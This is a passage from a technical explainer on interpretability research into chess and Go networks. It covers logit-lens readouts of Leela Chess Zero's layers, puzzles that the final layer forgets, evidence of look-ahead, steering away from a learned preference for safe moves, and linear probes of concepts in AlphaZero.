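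The real ratings also depend on how the policies choose their moves. The gap between layer 13 and the full network is 598 points when the policies play their top moves and 248 when they sample. The gap between layers 12 and 13 is 314 points with top moves and 54 with sampling. Sampling lets the probabilities of weaker moves affect the result, so the ratings reflect more of the distribution used to compute the loss. But the effect of putting probability on a move in sampled games depends on how bad the move is, whereas cross-entropy depends on how many visits the search gave each move.

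The layer-wise players use only the policy head, so their ratings don't measure the value loss. The network also isn't trained to play well when the policy head is applied directly to a middle layer. A middle layer can lower the final loss by producing information that later layers use, even if the policy head can't yet turn that information into a better move.

Sandmann and colleagues measured cross-entropy against a reconstructed search target, but only for the last two layers and only on puzzles. On 23,601 puzzles that the full network solves, it fell from 1.026 nats at layer 13 to 0.523 at the final output. It rose by about the same amount on 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which a middle layer solves and the final output gets wrong. Sorting the puzzles by whether the final output was correct favors a fall in the first group and a rise in the second. The results show that the last layer can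 raise or lower the loss on individual positions, but not how it changes the average loss over ordinary games.

A loss curve for all the layers would be practical to produce. The search target for a position is the same for every layer, so one search per position is enough for all 16 policies. The searches for the puzzle targets ran for a median of 809 visits on solved puzzles and 861 on forgotten ones. Together with tests of the engine's normal search, they took about half a day on a workstation with two graphics cards. Running the same search on a sample of positions from ordinary games would produce the curve and show whether loss falls as strength slowly rises between layers 5 and 11.

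Until then, the strength ratings are good but indirect evidence that loss is lower at the end of the network than at the beginning. The full network almost certainly has a lower average loss than the input policy, because training directly lowers the final output's loss and the full network is nearly 2,000 Elo points stronger. A difference of a few Elo points between neighboring layers in the middle phase is almost no evidence of a difference in loss.

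### Rankings, entropy and divergence

Steady gains in playing strength could give the impression that each layer makes a small improvement to the same list of moves. Sandmann and colleagues tested this on 10,000 positions from CCRL, a collection of games between chess engines, using five other measures:

- *Kendall's tau.* This compares each layer's ranking of the moves with the final ranking. It is negative in the early layers and stays low until about layer 12, then rises sharply. The result is nearly the same when the comparison covers only moves that reach the top five at some layer.
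- *Jensen-Shannon divergence.* This measures how far a layer's probabilities are from the final ones, using the average of the two distributions as a reference. It is zero when they match and at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, when they have no moves in common. The median stays high until the last few layers.
- *Entropy.* The median entropy of a layer's move probabilities changes little with depth.
- *Probability of the final top move.* The median is near zero in the first layers, rises roughly in a straight line, and then climbs more steeply at the end.
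- *Size of the feed-forward output.* This measures how large a correction the feed-forward sublayer produces. It is by far the largest in the last layer.

The medians cover positions with very different results. At every layer, the eventual top move already has a probability of 60% to 80% in some positions, while in others the layer's ranking of moves is very different from the final one. Some layers are very certain in one position and very uncertain in another, so the steady median entropy does not mean that certainty stays constant within each position.

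Progress through the layers can be uneven, as two puzzles that the full network solves show. In the first, a knight sacrifice leads to checkmate, and in the second, a knight gives check and wins material. The table gives the probability of the winning move, followed by −ln of that probability, which would be the cross-entropy if the winning move were the only target.

| Policy read from | Knight sacrifice | Loss | Knight check | Loss |
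|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 6.5% | 2.73 | 32.1% | 1.14 |
| Layer 0 | 0.09% | 7.01 | 0.05% | 7.60 |
| Layer 3 | 7.6% | 2.58 | 0.14% | 6.57 |
| Layer 6 | 26.7% | 1.32 | 0.50% | 5.30 |
| Layer 9 | 19.0% | 1.66 | 2.2% | 3.81 |
| Layer 11 | 39.1% | 0.94 | 1.7% | 4.06 |
| Layer 12 | 28.0% | 1.27 | 1.7% | 4.10 |
| Layer 13 | 49.2% | 0.71 | 24.4% | 1.41 |
| Full network | 87.6% | 0.13 | 65.3% | 0.43 |

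In the first puzzle, the sacrifice becomes the top move at layer 6, but a queen check that loses the queen ranks above it at layers 9 and 10. Sandmann and colleagues think this reflects a learned rule of thumb that queen checks are often worth considering. A quiet rook move is then the top move at layer 12, before the sacrifice returns to first place.

In the second puzzle, the winning move reaches a probability of 11.6% at layer 2, stays below 3% from layer 3 through layer 12, and becomes the top choice only in the final output. The input policy gives it a much higher probability than layer 12 does, even though layer 12 is rated about 1,000 Elo points above the input. A third puzzle has the opposite pattern. The winning queen capture has a probability of 51% at layer 0 and 81% at layer 2, then drops to 41% at layer 3.

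These examples rule out a version of iterative inference in which loss falls at every layer for every position. The average loss could still fall, because improvements in some positions could outweigh worse predictions in others. The examples also fit poorly with the idea that the layers refine a single prediction, since the leading move changes several times.

In the first version of their paper, Sandmann and colleagues made the same comparison for three sizes of GPT-2, an early language model. They followed the tokens that reached the top 100 at any layer and compared each layer's ranking of them with the final ranking. After a jump at the first layer, Kendall's tau rose almost in a straight line. They concluded that the chess network reorders its options much more than the language models do. The contrast may also reflect differences in the tests. The standard lens is enough for GPT-2,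 because it does not normalize the stream between layers, and GPT-2's rankings cover far more options than the few dozen legal moves in a chess position.

### Similarity to the final output is not loss

Kendall's tau, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the probability of the final top move all compare a layer's output with the network's final output, while the training loss compares an output with the search's visit counts. Because the final layer is compared with itself, it always has a tau of 1 and a divergence of zero, even when its move is a blunder.

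In the three-move position, suppose the final output assigns 20%, 70% and 10%, while a middle layer assigns 60%, 30% and 10%. The middle layer is far from the final output, but its cross-entropy against the search is lower, at 0.83 compared with 1.43. A researcher who used similarity to the final output in place of loss would rank the two in the wrong order. A middle layer's high divergence from the final output therefore does not prove that its loss is high, although the two probably occur together in positions where the final output is close to the search.

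Loss can also fall while entropy stays constant, because entropy measures how concentrated the probabilities are, regardless of whether they favor the right move. For example, if the target probabilities for three moves are 90%, 5% and 5%, a layer that assigns 10%, 80% and 10% has the same entropy as one that assigns 80%, 10% and 10%. Both have an entropy of 0.64 nats, but the first has a cross-entropy of 2.20 nats and the second 0.43.

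Playing strength and ranking similarity can also change independently. A player needs only one good move per position, and many positions have several. If a middle layer ranks one sound developing move first and the final output ranks an equally good one first, their rankings differ but the middle layer plays no worse. Most of the comparisons in tau also involve moves that neither layer would play.

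### Can the policy head read a middle layer?

During training, the policy head receives only streams from the final layer. The lens gives it inputs unlike any it received in training, even after the adapted normalizations. A low rating for a middle layer could mean that the layer contains little useful information about moves, or that the information is in a form the head cannot use. Some of the large gain in the last three layers could come from converting existing information into a form the head can use.

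There are reasons to think the lens recovers something real. Residual connections carry information forward without changing its basic format, and each of the 64 squares keeps its own place in the stream. Even the policy read from the input shows a recognizable bias toward queen moves in one puzzle. Leela also prepares its input more than a language model does, combining the recent history of the board with a map of possible piece movements. Sandmann and colleagues suggest this preparation may explain why the lens gives meaningful results before the first layer. But their tournament did not include a player that moved at random, so the table does not show how much of the input's rating of 351 reflects skill.

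The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) addresses the format problem by training a small translator for each layer, which multiplies the stream by a matrix and adds a bias before passing it to the output head. Training adjusts the matrix and bias to bring the translated layer's predictions as close as possible to the network's final predictions. This makes the translated stream more like the inputs the head normally receives.

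This repair can hide disagreement between the layers. Sandmann and colleagues point out that the translator's training penalizes the differences from the final output that they wanted to find. If the last layers consistently reduce the probability of a certain kind of move, the translator can learn to reduce it too, and the middle layer will appear to agree with the final output already. Because one translator serves all positions, it can hide regular disagreements but not all of them.

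Training the translators on the search's visit counts instead would avoid this bias and give a loss for each layer. But such a translator might predict good moves by combining information that the network never combines. The result would measure what a simple translator can extract from a layer, whereas the plain logit lens measures what the existing policy head can extract.

### A lens on a Go network

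In 2023, researchers applied the logit lens to Leela Zero, the open-source Go program from which the chess project grew. Its strongest network has 40 residual blocks, and they passed the residual stream after each block through the policy head. On two example boards, the moves that ended up with the highest scores already stood out by layer 10. But across 50 boards from real games, the probabilities did not come close to the final ones until after layer 30. The researchers took this as support for the view that layers refine a guess.

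Both networks reach their final probabilities late, about three quarters of the way through the layers in Go and four fifths in chess. The Go researchers measured the KL divergence from the final policy, which, like the similarity measures in chess, does not show whether the later guesses were better.

Their experiments on ladders also show how a layer can matter without improving the policy read out with the lens. A ladder is a chain of forced moves that runs diagonally across the board. It normally captures the defender's stones, but it fails if another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, is in its path. The network gave the move that continues the ladder an average log probability of −0.93 without a breaker and −3.38 with one.

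The researchers then ran the network on a board without a breaker, but replaced some of its activations with those from a matching board that had one. Replacing a single channel (one of 256 features the network computes at every point on the board) in the first five layers produced 80% of the breaker's effect. Yet layers before the tenth had almost no direct effect on the output. The early layers detected the breaker, and later layers used that information to lower the move's probability.

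Leela Chess Zero's middle layers could be doing similar preparatory work. Playing strength grows slowly between layers 5 and 11, which shows that the policy head gains little from each successive layer, but the network could still play much worse without those layers.

### Changing the requested skill of a frozen network

The role of each layer can also change while the weights stay the same. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, a network of the Chessformer design that imitates human players. Along with the board, Maia-3 takes an Elo rating as input and predicts what a player of that rating would do. The rating k enters as a blend of two learned vectors, one for weak play and one for strong play:

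skill vector = γ × weak + (1 − γ) × strong, where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

At a requested Elo of 700, the weak vector makes up 86% of the blend. At 2500, the two vectors have equal shares. Only this blend changes when a user asks for stronger play.

Litman used the version with 23 million parameters, which has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7. Each layer has 16 attention heads, which move information between squares. For each of four pieces, he collected 500 positions in which that piece can fork the enemy king and queen, meaning attack both with one move. At each of 19 Elo settings, he removed the heads one at a time and recorded how much the network's score for the forking move changed. The size of the change is the head's causal mass. The causal center is the average layer number, weighted by causal mass.

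Suppose two heads affect a move, one in layer 2 with a mass of 2 and one in layer 5 with a mass of 1. The causal center is (2 × 2 + 5 × 1) / 3 = 3. If the mass of the layer 5 head grows to 4, the center moves to (2 × 2 + 5 × 4) / 6 = 4, although the layer 2 head contributes as much as before.

Litman computed the main result on positions where the fork was the network's top move at every rating setting, to make sure he was measuring a move the network would play. Between requested ratings of 700 and 2500, the causal center moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper for pawn, bishop and rook forks. It moved deeper at all 18 steps for every piece, but by unequal amounts. For knights, more than 60% of the change came between 700 and 1200.

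The cause resembles the two-head example. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount to the forks at every setting. Two deeper heads, in layers 5 and 7, contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at the highest setting as at the lowest, and ended up with 30% of the total causal mass. The head in layer 5 appears to connect valuable pieces with squares from which a knight could fork them. Litman infers this from the head's attention pattern and calls his explanation a first pass.

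Growing confidence in a good move does not fully explain the shift. The most likely alternatives to the fork lost probability as the requested Elo rose, but their causal centers still moved 0.22 to 0.29 layers deeper. The centers for blunders that left a piece unprotected moved by 0.21 to 0.32 layers. As a check, Litman used a logit lens to find the layer at which the fork's score passed 75% of its final value. That layer also came later as the requested Elo increased. Like other lens measurements, this check can detect only information that the policy head can read, and its threshold depends on the final score.

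Litman compares his result with evidence that stronger human players plan further ahead, but the puzzles in his study offer little support for a link between computation deeper in the network and looking more moves ahead. After subtracting the shift for the best alternative move, the causal center moved by 0.15 layers for puzzles with checkmate in one move and by 0.12 for checkmate in three, a difference within the margins of error. The kind of tactic affected the shift more than the length of the solution did.

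The Elo setting specifies the rating the network should imitate, but Litman did not measure the network's actual playing strength or its loss at each setting. If the network imitates players accurately, it should play much better at a setting of 2500 than at 700. The effect on loss would depend on whose moves serve as the targets. The higher setting should lower the loss on games between players rated 2500 and raise it on games between players rated 700, because the network would predict moves that the weaker players usually miss.

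## Why does the final layer sometimes discard a correct move?

The final layer improves Leela Chess Zero's play more than any other layer, but in some puzzles, called forgotten puzzles, it replaces a winning move that an earlier layer ranked first. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe moves. When they weakened that preference, most of the winning moves returned, which supports their explanation without proving it. In most forgotten puzzles, the final layer also raises the policy loss.

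### How common are forgotten puzzles?

For each layer, Sandmann and colleagues tracked two solve rates on their 10,000 Lichess puzzles. The current rate is the share that the layer's own policy solves. The cumulative rate is the share that this layer or any earlier one solves, so it cannot fall from one layer to the next. At the final output, the gap between the two rates is the share of forgotten puzzles, which an earlier layer solved but the final output does not.

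The full network solves 88.6% of the puzzles. The steering results described below imply that about 450 of the rest were forgotten, meaning that an earlier layer solved them but the final layer did not. That puts the final cumulative rate, the share of puzzles solved by at least one layer, at about 93%. Some of the gap between the two rates could be luck, because the cumulative rate counts 15 earlier attempts at each puzzle. About 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones, but this doesn't rule out luck, since sacrifices may be hard to find at any layer.

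To get a larger sample, the researchers searched about 900,000 Lichess puzzles for positions that met four conditions:

- The solution has at least three moves, counting both players' moves.
- A weaker Leela network gives the first move a probability below 5% and the opponent's reply a probability above 70%, so the puzzle is hard but the reply is predictable.
- The correct first move is the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the final output.
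- Once the earlier moves are on the board, the full network gives each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%.

This produced 8,648 forgotten puzzles, and a similar filter produced 23,601 solved ones. Forgotten puzzles make up 27% of the combined total, but both sets contain only hard tactical positions, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary games.

In the larger set, 87% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and more than three quarters start with a check. In 68% of the puzzles, the network plays a quiet move instead. At layer 13, the second to last, the correct move still ranks first in only 43.7% of the puzzles, so it often loses first place before the final layer. The margin can also be tiny. In one puzzle, the final output gives a winning queen sacrifice 35.99% and a pawn move 36.12%.

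### A forgotten checkmate

In one puzzle, a queen capture with check on f1 forces checkmate on the next move. The table shows the capture's probability and the combined probability of three quiet moves that rank above it in the final output. The loss is again −ln of the winning move's probability.

| Policy read from | Queen capture | Three quiet moves | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.2% | 5.38 |
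| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.1% | 0.78 |
| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 0.1% | 0.41 |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 0.7% | 0.51 |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.4% | 0.12 |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 10.7% | 1.18 |
| Full network | 5.8% | 75.0% | 2.85 |

All three quiet moves lose. Stockfish puts the opponent more than four pawns ahead after each of them.

The capture's early lead is weak evidence that layer 0 has found the checkmate. Three other queen captures share another 52% at that layer, so the layer seems to favor queen captures in general. By layer 12 the other three have fallen below 6% combined, which suggests the network can now distinguish the winning capture from the losing ones.

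The value head's estimate is far too low in the puzzle position but accurate after the correct move. It gives the player a 1.4% chance of winning in the puzzle position, 99.8% after the capture and at most 0.3% after any other move. A program that tried every move and compared the value head's estimates would play the checkmate. Across the forgotten set, the value head's average win probability is 21.6% in the puzzle position and 75.6% after the correct move. In 97% of the puzzles, its estimate is higher after the correct move than after the policy head's move.

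### Evidence that Leela looks ahead

The middle layers might reach the right moves through luck or simple rules, such as a preference for checks. They might also look ahead, working out later moves before the network settles on the first. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested for look-ahead in about 22,500 hard puzzles that Leela solves. They count each player's turn as a separate move, so the third move is the first player's second.

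Their main method was activation patching. They ran Leela on a puzzle and on an altered board with one piece added, removed or moved. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but barely affected a weaker network's, because such changes should matter more to look-ahead than to simple rules. They then copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered board into the run on the original board. If the correct move's probability dropped, that square held information Leela needed.

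The important square was often the one where the third move would land. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, averaged only 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues next examined how the information reaches the first move. An attention head has 64 × 64 entries, which control how much information moves from each square to every other square. In one head in layer 12, they set a single entry to zero, so that the head could no longer move information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, enough to take a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero had a much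 smaller effect. They also trained a probe on the network's activations, and it predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

The evidence is strongest for puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. These make up 83% of the puzzles, and the effects were weaker in the rest. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) also found that the layer 12 head matters most when the opponent recaptures and the player's next move goes to a different square. Some other patterns depended on other heads, and some had no single head with a large effect.

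Cruz extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes still predicted the seventh move's destination more accurately than probes on a network with random weights, but their accuracy was low. The network also seems to consider more than one line. In puzzles with an alternative solution, altering the squares that one line needed often led the network to choose the other.

### Does look-ahead fail in forgotten puzzles?

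Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. Patching the third move's destination again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, though smaller than in solved puzzles. They counted look-ahead as present when this effect was larger than 95% of the effects from patching a random square, which was true of 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could test.

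Zeroing the single entry in layer 12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In the checkmate puzzle, it reduced the queen capture's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. So part of the winning move's 5.8% came from look-ahead.

The probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy in forgotten puzzles and 90% in solved ones. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles. That network has learned nothing, so at least part of the gap is probably because the third move is harder to guess from the board in the forgotten puzzles.

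These tests show that information about the later moves is present, but a middle layer could still have ranked the right move first for another reason. The researchers checked this in 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and layer 13 ranked the right move first. Cutting the layer 12 entry removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other entries. When they also cut the matching entry in a layer 13 head, the share rose to 44.4%. They treat these figures as lower bounds because the information may also travel by other routes. Still, more than half of these puzzles provide no direct evidence that the middle layers needed look-ahead to rank the move first.

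The final layer's two sublayers seem to work in opposite directions. After the attention sublayer, the correct move ranks first in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, up from 43.7% at layer 13. The feed-forward sublayer then displaces it in all of these. This is also a good reason to think forgetting is more than a flaw in the logit lens, because the lens skips only one sublayer at that point.

### A shift toward safe moves

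Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favor safe moves. To measure this, they used terms from the hand-built evaluation in Stockfish 8, which scores features such as king safety and threats in centipawns. A layer's preference for a feature c is

Δc = Σ p(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)]

where p(m) is the layer's probability for move m, and the sum covers all legal moves. Suppose a sacrifice lowers the player's king safety by 20 centipawns and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives the sacrifice 70% and the quiet move 30% has a preference of −11. With the probabilities reversed, the preference is +1.

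On 10,000 positions from engine games, the early and middle layers favored moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. The late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. Playing strength rises sharply over the same layers, so the shift may help the network play better in ordinary positions.

To test whether the shift causes forgetting, the researchers steered the network away from safety in three steps:

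1. They calculated the direction in which a small change to the residual stream at a given layer would most increase the full network's preference for a feature.
2. They averaged this direction over 10,000 positions and all 64 squares, which gave one list of 768 numbers.
3. They added or subtracted a multiple of this list at every square and ran the remaining layers as usual.

Researchers chose the strength of the change on half of the 10,000 puzzles and measured the solve rate on the other half, repeating this with 200 random splits. Reducing the influence of the opponent's threats at layer 13 worked best. It raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, a far larger gain than random directions produced.

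With one fixed strength, the network solved 519 more puzzles and lost 129 that it had solved before. It recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles among the 10,000. The researchers then applied the same strength to the larger forgotten set, which they had not used to choose that strength. They removed the 53 puzzles that appear in both sets, and the network recovered 71.7% of the rest.

### Is the safety preference the cause?

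Steering shows that a safety-related change can bring back most of the winning moves, but this could also happen if safety were only part of the cause.

Several findings support the safety explanation. When Sandmann and colleagues used the puzzles to select the feature, layer and strength, the selected feature was a safety feature in all 200 splits. They also considered whether the safety features only stand in for checks, captures and sacrifices. Features that separate such moves well tend to steer better, but three of the four safety features worked better than this relationship predicts.

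When the researchers steered the network by changing the stream at layer 2, the winning move's probability hardly changed in the middle layers on the puzzles they recovered. About three quarters of the gain in its log odds appeared at the final layer. This suggests that steering weakens the final layer's effect on the winning move rather than helping the earlier layers find it.

The main difficulty is that the winning move in a forgotten puzzle is a check, capture or sacrifice 98.3% of the time, so any change that promotes such aggressive moves will recover many of them. Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Nearly half of the 519 gains came from these puzzles, where the network had no earlier solution to restore. Features unrelated to safety helped too, though less.

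Sandmann and colleagues tested steering on puzzles but did not rate the steered network in full games. If it played worse in full games, the preference for safety would be one that usually helps but fails in unusual positions. They call safety a primary cause but acknowledge that they have not shown how the network implements this preference. Stronger evidence would come from finding the parts of the last feed-forward sublayer that suppress winning moves, showing that they respond to danger, and switching them off.

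### Loss at the last two layers

Sandmann and colleagues reconstructed the search targets for the forgotten puzzles, and these targets rule out the possibility that the network was trained to choose safe moves in those positions because the search favored them.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Target probability of the correct move, mean | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Correct move has the most visits | 99.4% | 100.0% |
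| Layer 13 probability of the correct move, median | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Final probability of the correct move, median | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Cross-entropy at layer 13 | 1.716 | 1.026 |
| Cross-entropy at the final output | 2.223 | 0.523 |
| Layer 13 closer to the target than the final output | 77.5% | 7.3% |

The search almost always found the solution, even though it started from the policy that ranks another move first. It missed the solution in only 49 of the forgotten puzzles. In most of those, the value head wrongly rated the position after the winning move as lost, so the search gave the move few visits.

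In both sets, the final layer changes the average loss mostly by changing the correct move's probability, because the target gives nearly all its weight to that move. In forgotten puzzles, the median probability of the correct move falls from 26.2% to 15.9%. This raises −ln p by 0.50, close to the measured rise of 0.51 nats in average loss. Loss and move choice therefore agree in most of these positions, since the layer that gets the move wrong also has the higher loss.

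Changes in loss do not always match whether the final move is correct. The final layer lowers the loss in 22.5% of the forgotten puzzles, even though it ends up with the wrong move, and raises it in 7.3% of the solved ones, even though it has the right move. Layer 13 is closer to the target in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles but ranks the correct move first in only about 44%. In many of the others, the final layer makes an already wrong policy worse.

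The loss can also change without affecting which move the network chooses. In the published examples, the final output gives most hopeless moves a probability of about 0.2% to 0.3%, which is higher than many of them have at layer 12. This is probably because the search used in training tries every legal move at least once.

The final layer adds almost 600 Elo points despite this damage because it helps in more positions than it harms. Even in these two sets, where forgotten puzzles are far more common than in the original 10,000, the average loss falls from 1.21 at layer 13 to 0.98 at the final output. At the measured rates, forgotten puzzles would have to make up half of all positions before the final layer raised the average loss. Between layer 13 and the final output, the network also gains the correct move in about 5,500 puzzles and loses it in about 3,800.

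Forgetting also does less harm in games than the checkmate example suggests. In forgotten puzzles, the final policy places 55% of its probability on moves that leave the position within two pawns of equality, and 27% on moves that lose. With many of these errors, the model therefore misses a win but does not lose the game.

Because the researchers sorted the puzzles by whether the final output was right, the 77.5% figure cannot show that layer 13 is better in general, or even across all puzzles. But the sorting doesn't explain why the search agrees so consistently with the puzzles' solutions, so it doesn't undermine the finding that these are real errors by the network.

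These positions most likely never occurred in training, so none of these losses is part of Leela's training loss. A network can therefore have a low training loss and still do badly on such positions. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the preference for safety is sensible in the positions Leela trained on and carries over to rare ones where it is wrong. This explanation fits the results, but they did not measure how often safe moves were right in the training data.

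The value loss would probably also be high. If these positions had come up in self-play, the search would usually have found the winning move and won the game, so an average win prediction of 21.6% would have been too low. The researchers did not calculate the value loss.

### How search changes the comparison

Search can recover the correct move in most forgotten puzzles, because the value head correctly rates the position as winning once the search has tried that move. Sandmann and colleagues ran the engine with the normal policy and with the policy read from layer 13, using the full network's value head in both cases. The table gives the share of puzzles in which the engine played the correct first move. The last two columns combine the forgotten and solved sets.

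| Positions searched | Forgotten, final policy | Forgotten, layer 13 | Solved, layer 13 | Both sets, final policy | Both sets, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 76.7% | 73.2% | 67.9% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% | 87.6% | 92.4% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% | 94.2% | 96.1% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 98.5% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

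On the solved set, the final policy stays at or very near 100% with every budget.

The final layer solves more of the combined puzzles than layer 13 without search, but layer 13 solves more when the search covers only eight positions, even though its average loss is higher. In most solved puzzles, layer 13 already gives the winning move enough probability for a short search to find it, so the higher probability from the final layer helps little. In forgotten puzzles, the final layer gives the winning move a lower probability than layer 13 does, so the search takes longer to find it.

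This reversal applies to hard tactical puzzles, excluding those that no layer solved. The researchers did not play the two versions of the engine against each other, so the layer 13 policy could still be weaker in ordinary play with the same search.

### Other Leela networks

Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in four other published Leela networks, with 10 or 15 layers and between 256 and 768 numbers per square, so the effect is not an accident of one training run. They ran the look-ahead, steering and loss tests only on the original network, so the other networks may forget moves for different reasons. All Leela transformers also normalize the residual stream itself, which the more common transformer design does not do. Researchers would need to train a chess network of the more common design to find out whether this matters.

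## When and where do game concepts appear during training?

A chess network trained by self-play begins to represent many human concepts while its play is improving fastest. In Hex, the program can use a concept with the help of search before probes detect any improvement in the network's representation of it. The main chess and Hex studies compare concepts with play but do not plot the training loss, so the connection between concepts and loss is mostly inferred.

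### How a linear probe works

A linear probe tests whether a simple formula can read a concept from a network's activations. Researchers build one in four steps:

1. *Label positions.* They choose a concept, such as "the player to move is in check", and work out its value in many positions.
2. *Collect activations.* They run the network on each position, with its weights frozen, and save the numbers at one layer.
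3. *Fit the probe.* They find the coefficients w and constant b for which the weighted sum w·z + b of the activations z best predicts the label. For a yes-or-no concept, a further function turns the sum into a probability.
4. *Test it.* They measure its accuracy on positions that played no part in the fitting.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, applied this method to AlphaZero's chess network. They took positions from 100,000 human games and removed duplicates, then trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on up to 30,000 others. A longer 2021 preprint with the same title gives more detail. Each of the network's 20 layers produces 16,384 numbers, enough for a probe to fit chance patterns in its training positions, so the researchers penalized large coefficients in a way that sets most of them to zero.

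For a concept with a range of values, they scored the probe with

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value in a position, g is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average of the true values. Suppose four positions have mobility scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the probe predicts 1, 2, 4 and 5. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average to 20, so r² is 0.9. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus one, so guessing scores 0 and 90% accuracy scores 0.8.

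The board already determines the value of every one of these concepts, so a layer can only make that information easier to read. McGrath and colleagues measured how much easier by comparing each layer with the raw input and with the same layer of an untrained network. They used the same human games at every checkpoint, so a probe score of 0.5, unlike a self-play loss, means the same thing early and late in training.

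In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used a different control to study Hex. They rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way but kept the original labels. The shuffled boards contain the same information, though their patterns mean nothing in Hex. The researchers ran the network on these boards, trained a second set of probes on the results, and subtracted the second set's accuracy from the first's to get each concept's selectivity. If a probe is right on 92% of real boards and its counterpart is right on 70% of shuffled ones, the selectivity is 22 percentage points.

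Shuffling the cells doesn't affect a linear probe that reads the raw board, because the same coefficients in a new order give the same predictions. Selectivity at the input should therefore be close to zero, and any selectivity at a later layer comes from how the network processes the real arrangement of cells. A concept can still have low selectivity if it is easy to detect on both real and shuffled boards. Lovering and colleagues found this for ladders (forced sequences along an edge), perhaps because ladders have few possible configurations.

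### Chess concepts across steps and layers

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero for a million steps and fitted a separate probe for each concept at each layer and checkpoint they examined. Their concepts included 93 components of Stockfish 8's evaluation and 116 of their own, such as forks, pins and passed pawns. Their "what-when-where plots" show a concept's score at every combination of training step and layer.

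In many of the plots, the score is low at the input and stays low at every layer until about 32,000 training steps. From then on, it rises quickly with depth until about layer 10, where it levels off. Part of this rise occurs because the network uses convolutions, and it takes several convolutional layers to follow a bishop along a diagonal. McGrath and colleagues found a feature in layer 1 that traced diagonal moves of three squares or fewer.

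Some concepts follow other patterns:

| Concept | What the probes found |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total evaluation | Rises after 16,000 steps and levels off at 128,000; r² is above 0.75 after 10 layers from 64,000 steps |
| Opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Keeps rising through the whole network |
| Stockfish's threat score | Rises during training, then falls as AlphaZero gets stronger |
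| Stockfish's material score | Falls in the later layers after about 100,000 steps |
| Imbalance (the mix of piece types on each side) | Readable from early layers but not from the last one |
| Number of pawns on the same color squares as the player's bishop | Low at every layer and step |

Litman adds the bishop pair, which he reads from the plots as clearest very late in training, in the middle and later layers.

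A concept's probe score can fall without the network getting worse. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers may use the information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. AlphaZero's evaluation may also diverge from that of Stockfish 8, which supplies the labels, so a better network can have a lower probe score for concepts on which the two differ. An earlier analysis of AlphaZero's games suggested that it values material differently from Stockfish.

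The probe's largest errors on the total evaluation support this. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe rated White higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore a half-finished exchange, because its search extends until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to allow for the coming capture. The probe's predictions in these cases are wrong by Stockfish's definition but may be sensible judgments for AlphaZero.

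Concepts also become harder to detect in the later layers of a chess transformer. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports accuracies of about 80% to 85% for well-defined concepts in layers 2 to 5, then a smooth decline to layer 15 in ordinary chess. A researcher who probed only the final layer of either network would underestimate what it had computed.

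### Do chess concepts and playing strength rise together?

The 2022 paper's main text has no loss curve or Elo curve to compare with the probe scores, but both versions include matches between checkpoints. The table combines these with the probe results and a second analysis. In that analysis, McGrath and colleagues worked in the opposite direction from a probe, predicting the value head's output from Stockfish's scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats, space and imbalance. The results show which concepts correlate with the network's judgment of a position, whether or not any layer represents them clearly.

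| Training steps | Concepts | Later checkpoint's results |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 to 32,000 | Many probe scores begin to rise; material is the best predictor of the value head | Won all 100 games |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | Total evaluation passes r² = 0.75; king safety, threats and mobility count for more | 343 to 365 Elo higher |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | Total evaluation levels off; relative piece values settle near the conventional ones | 123 to 152 Elo higher |

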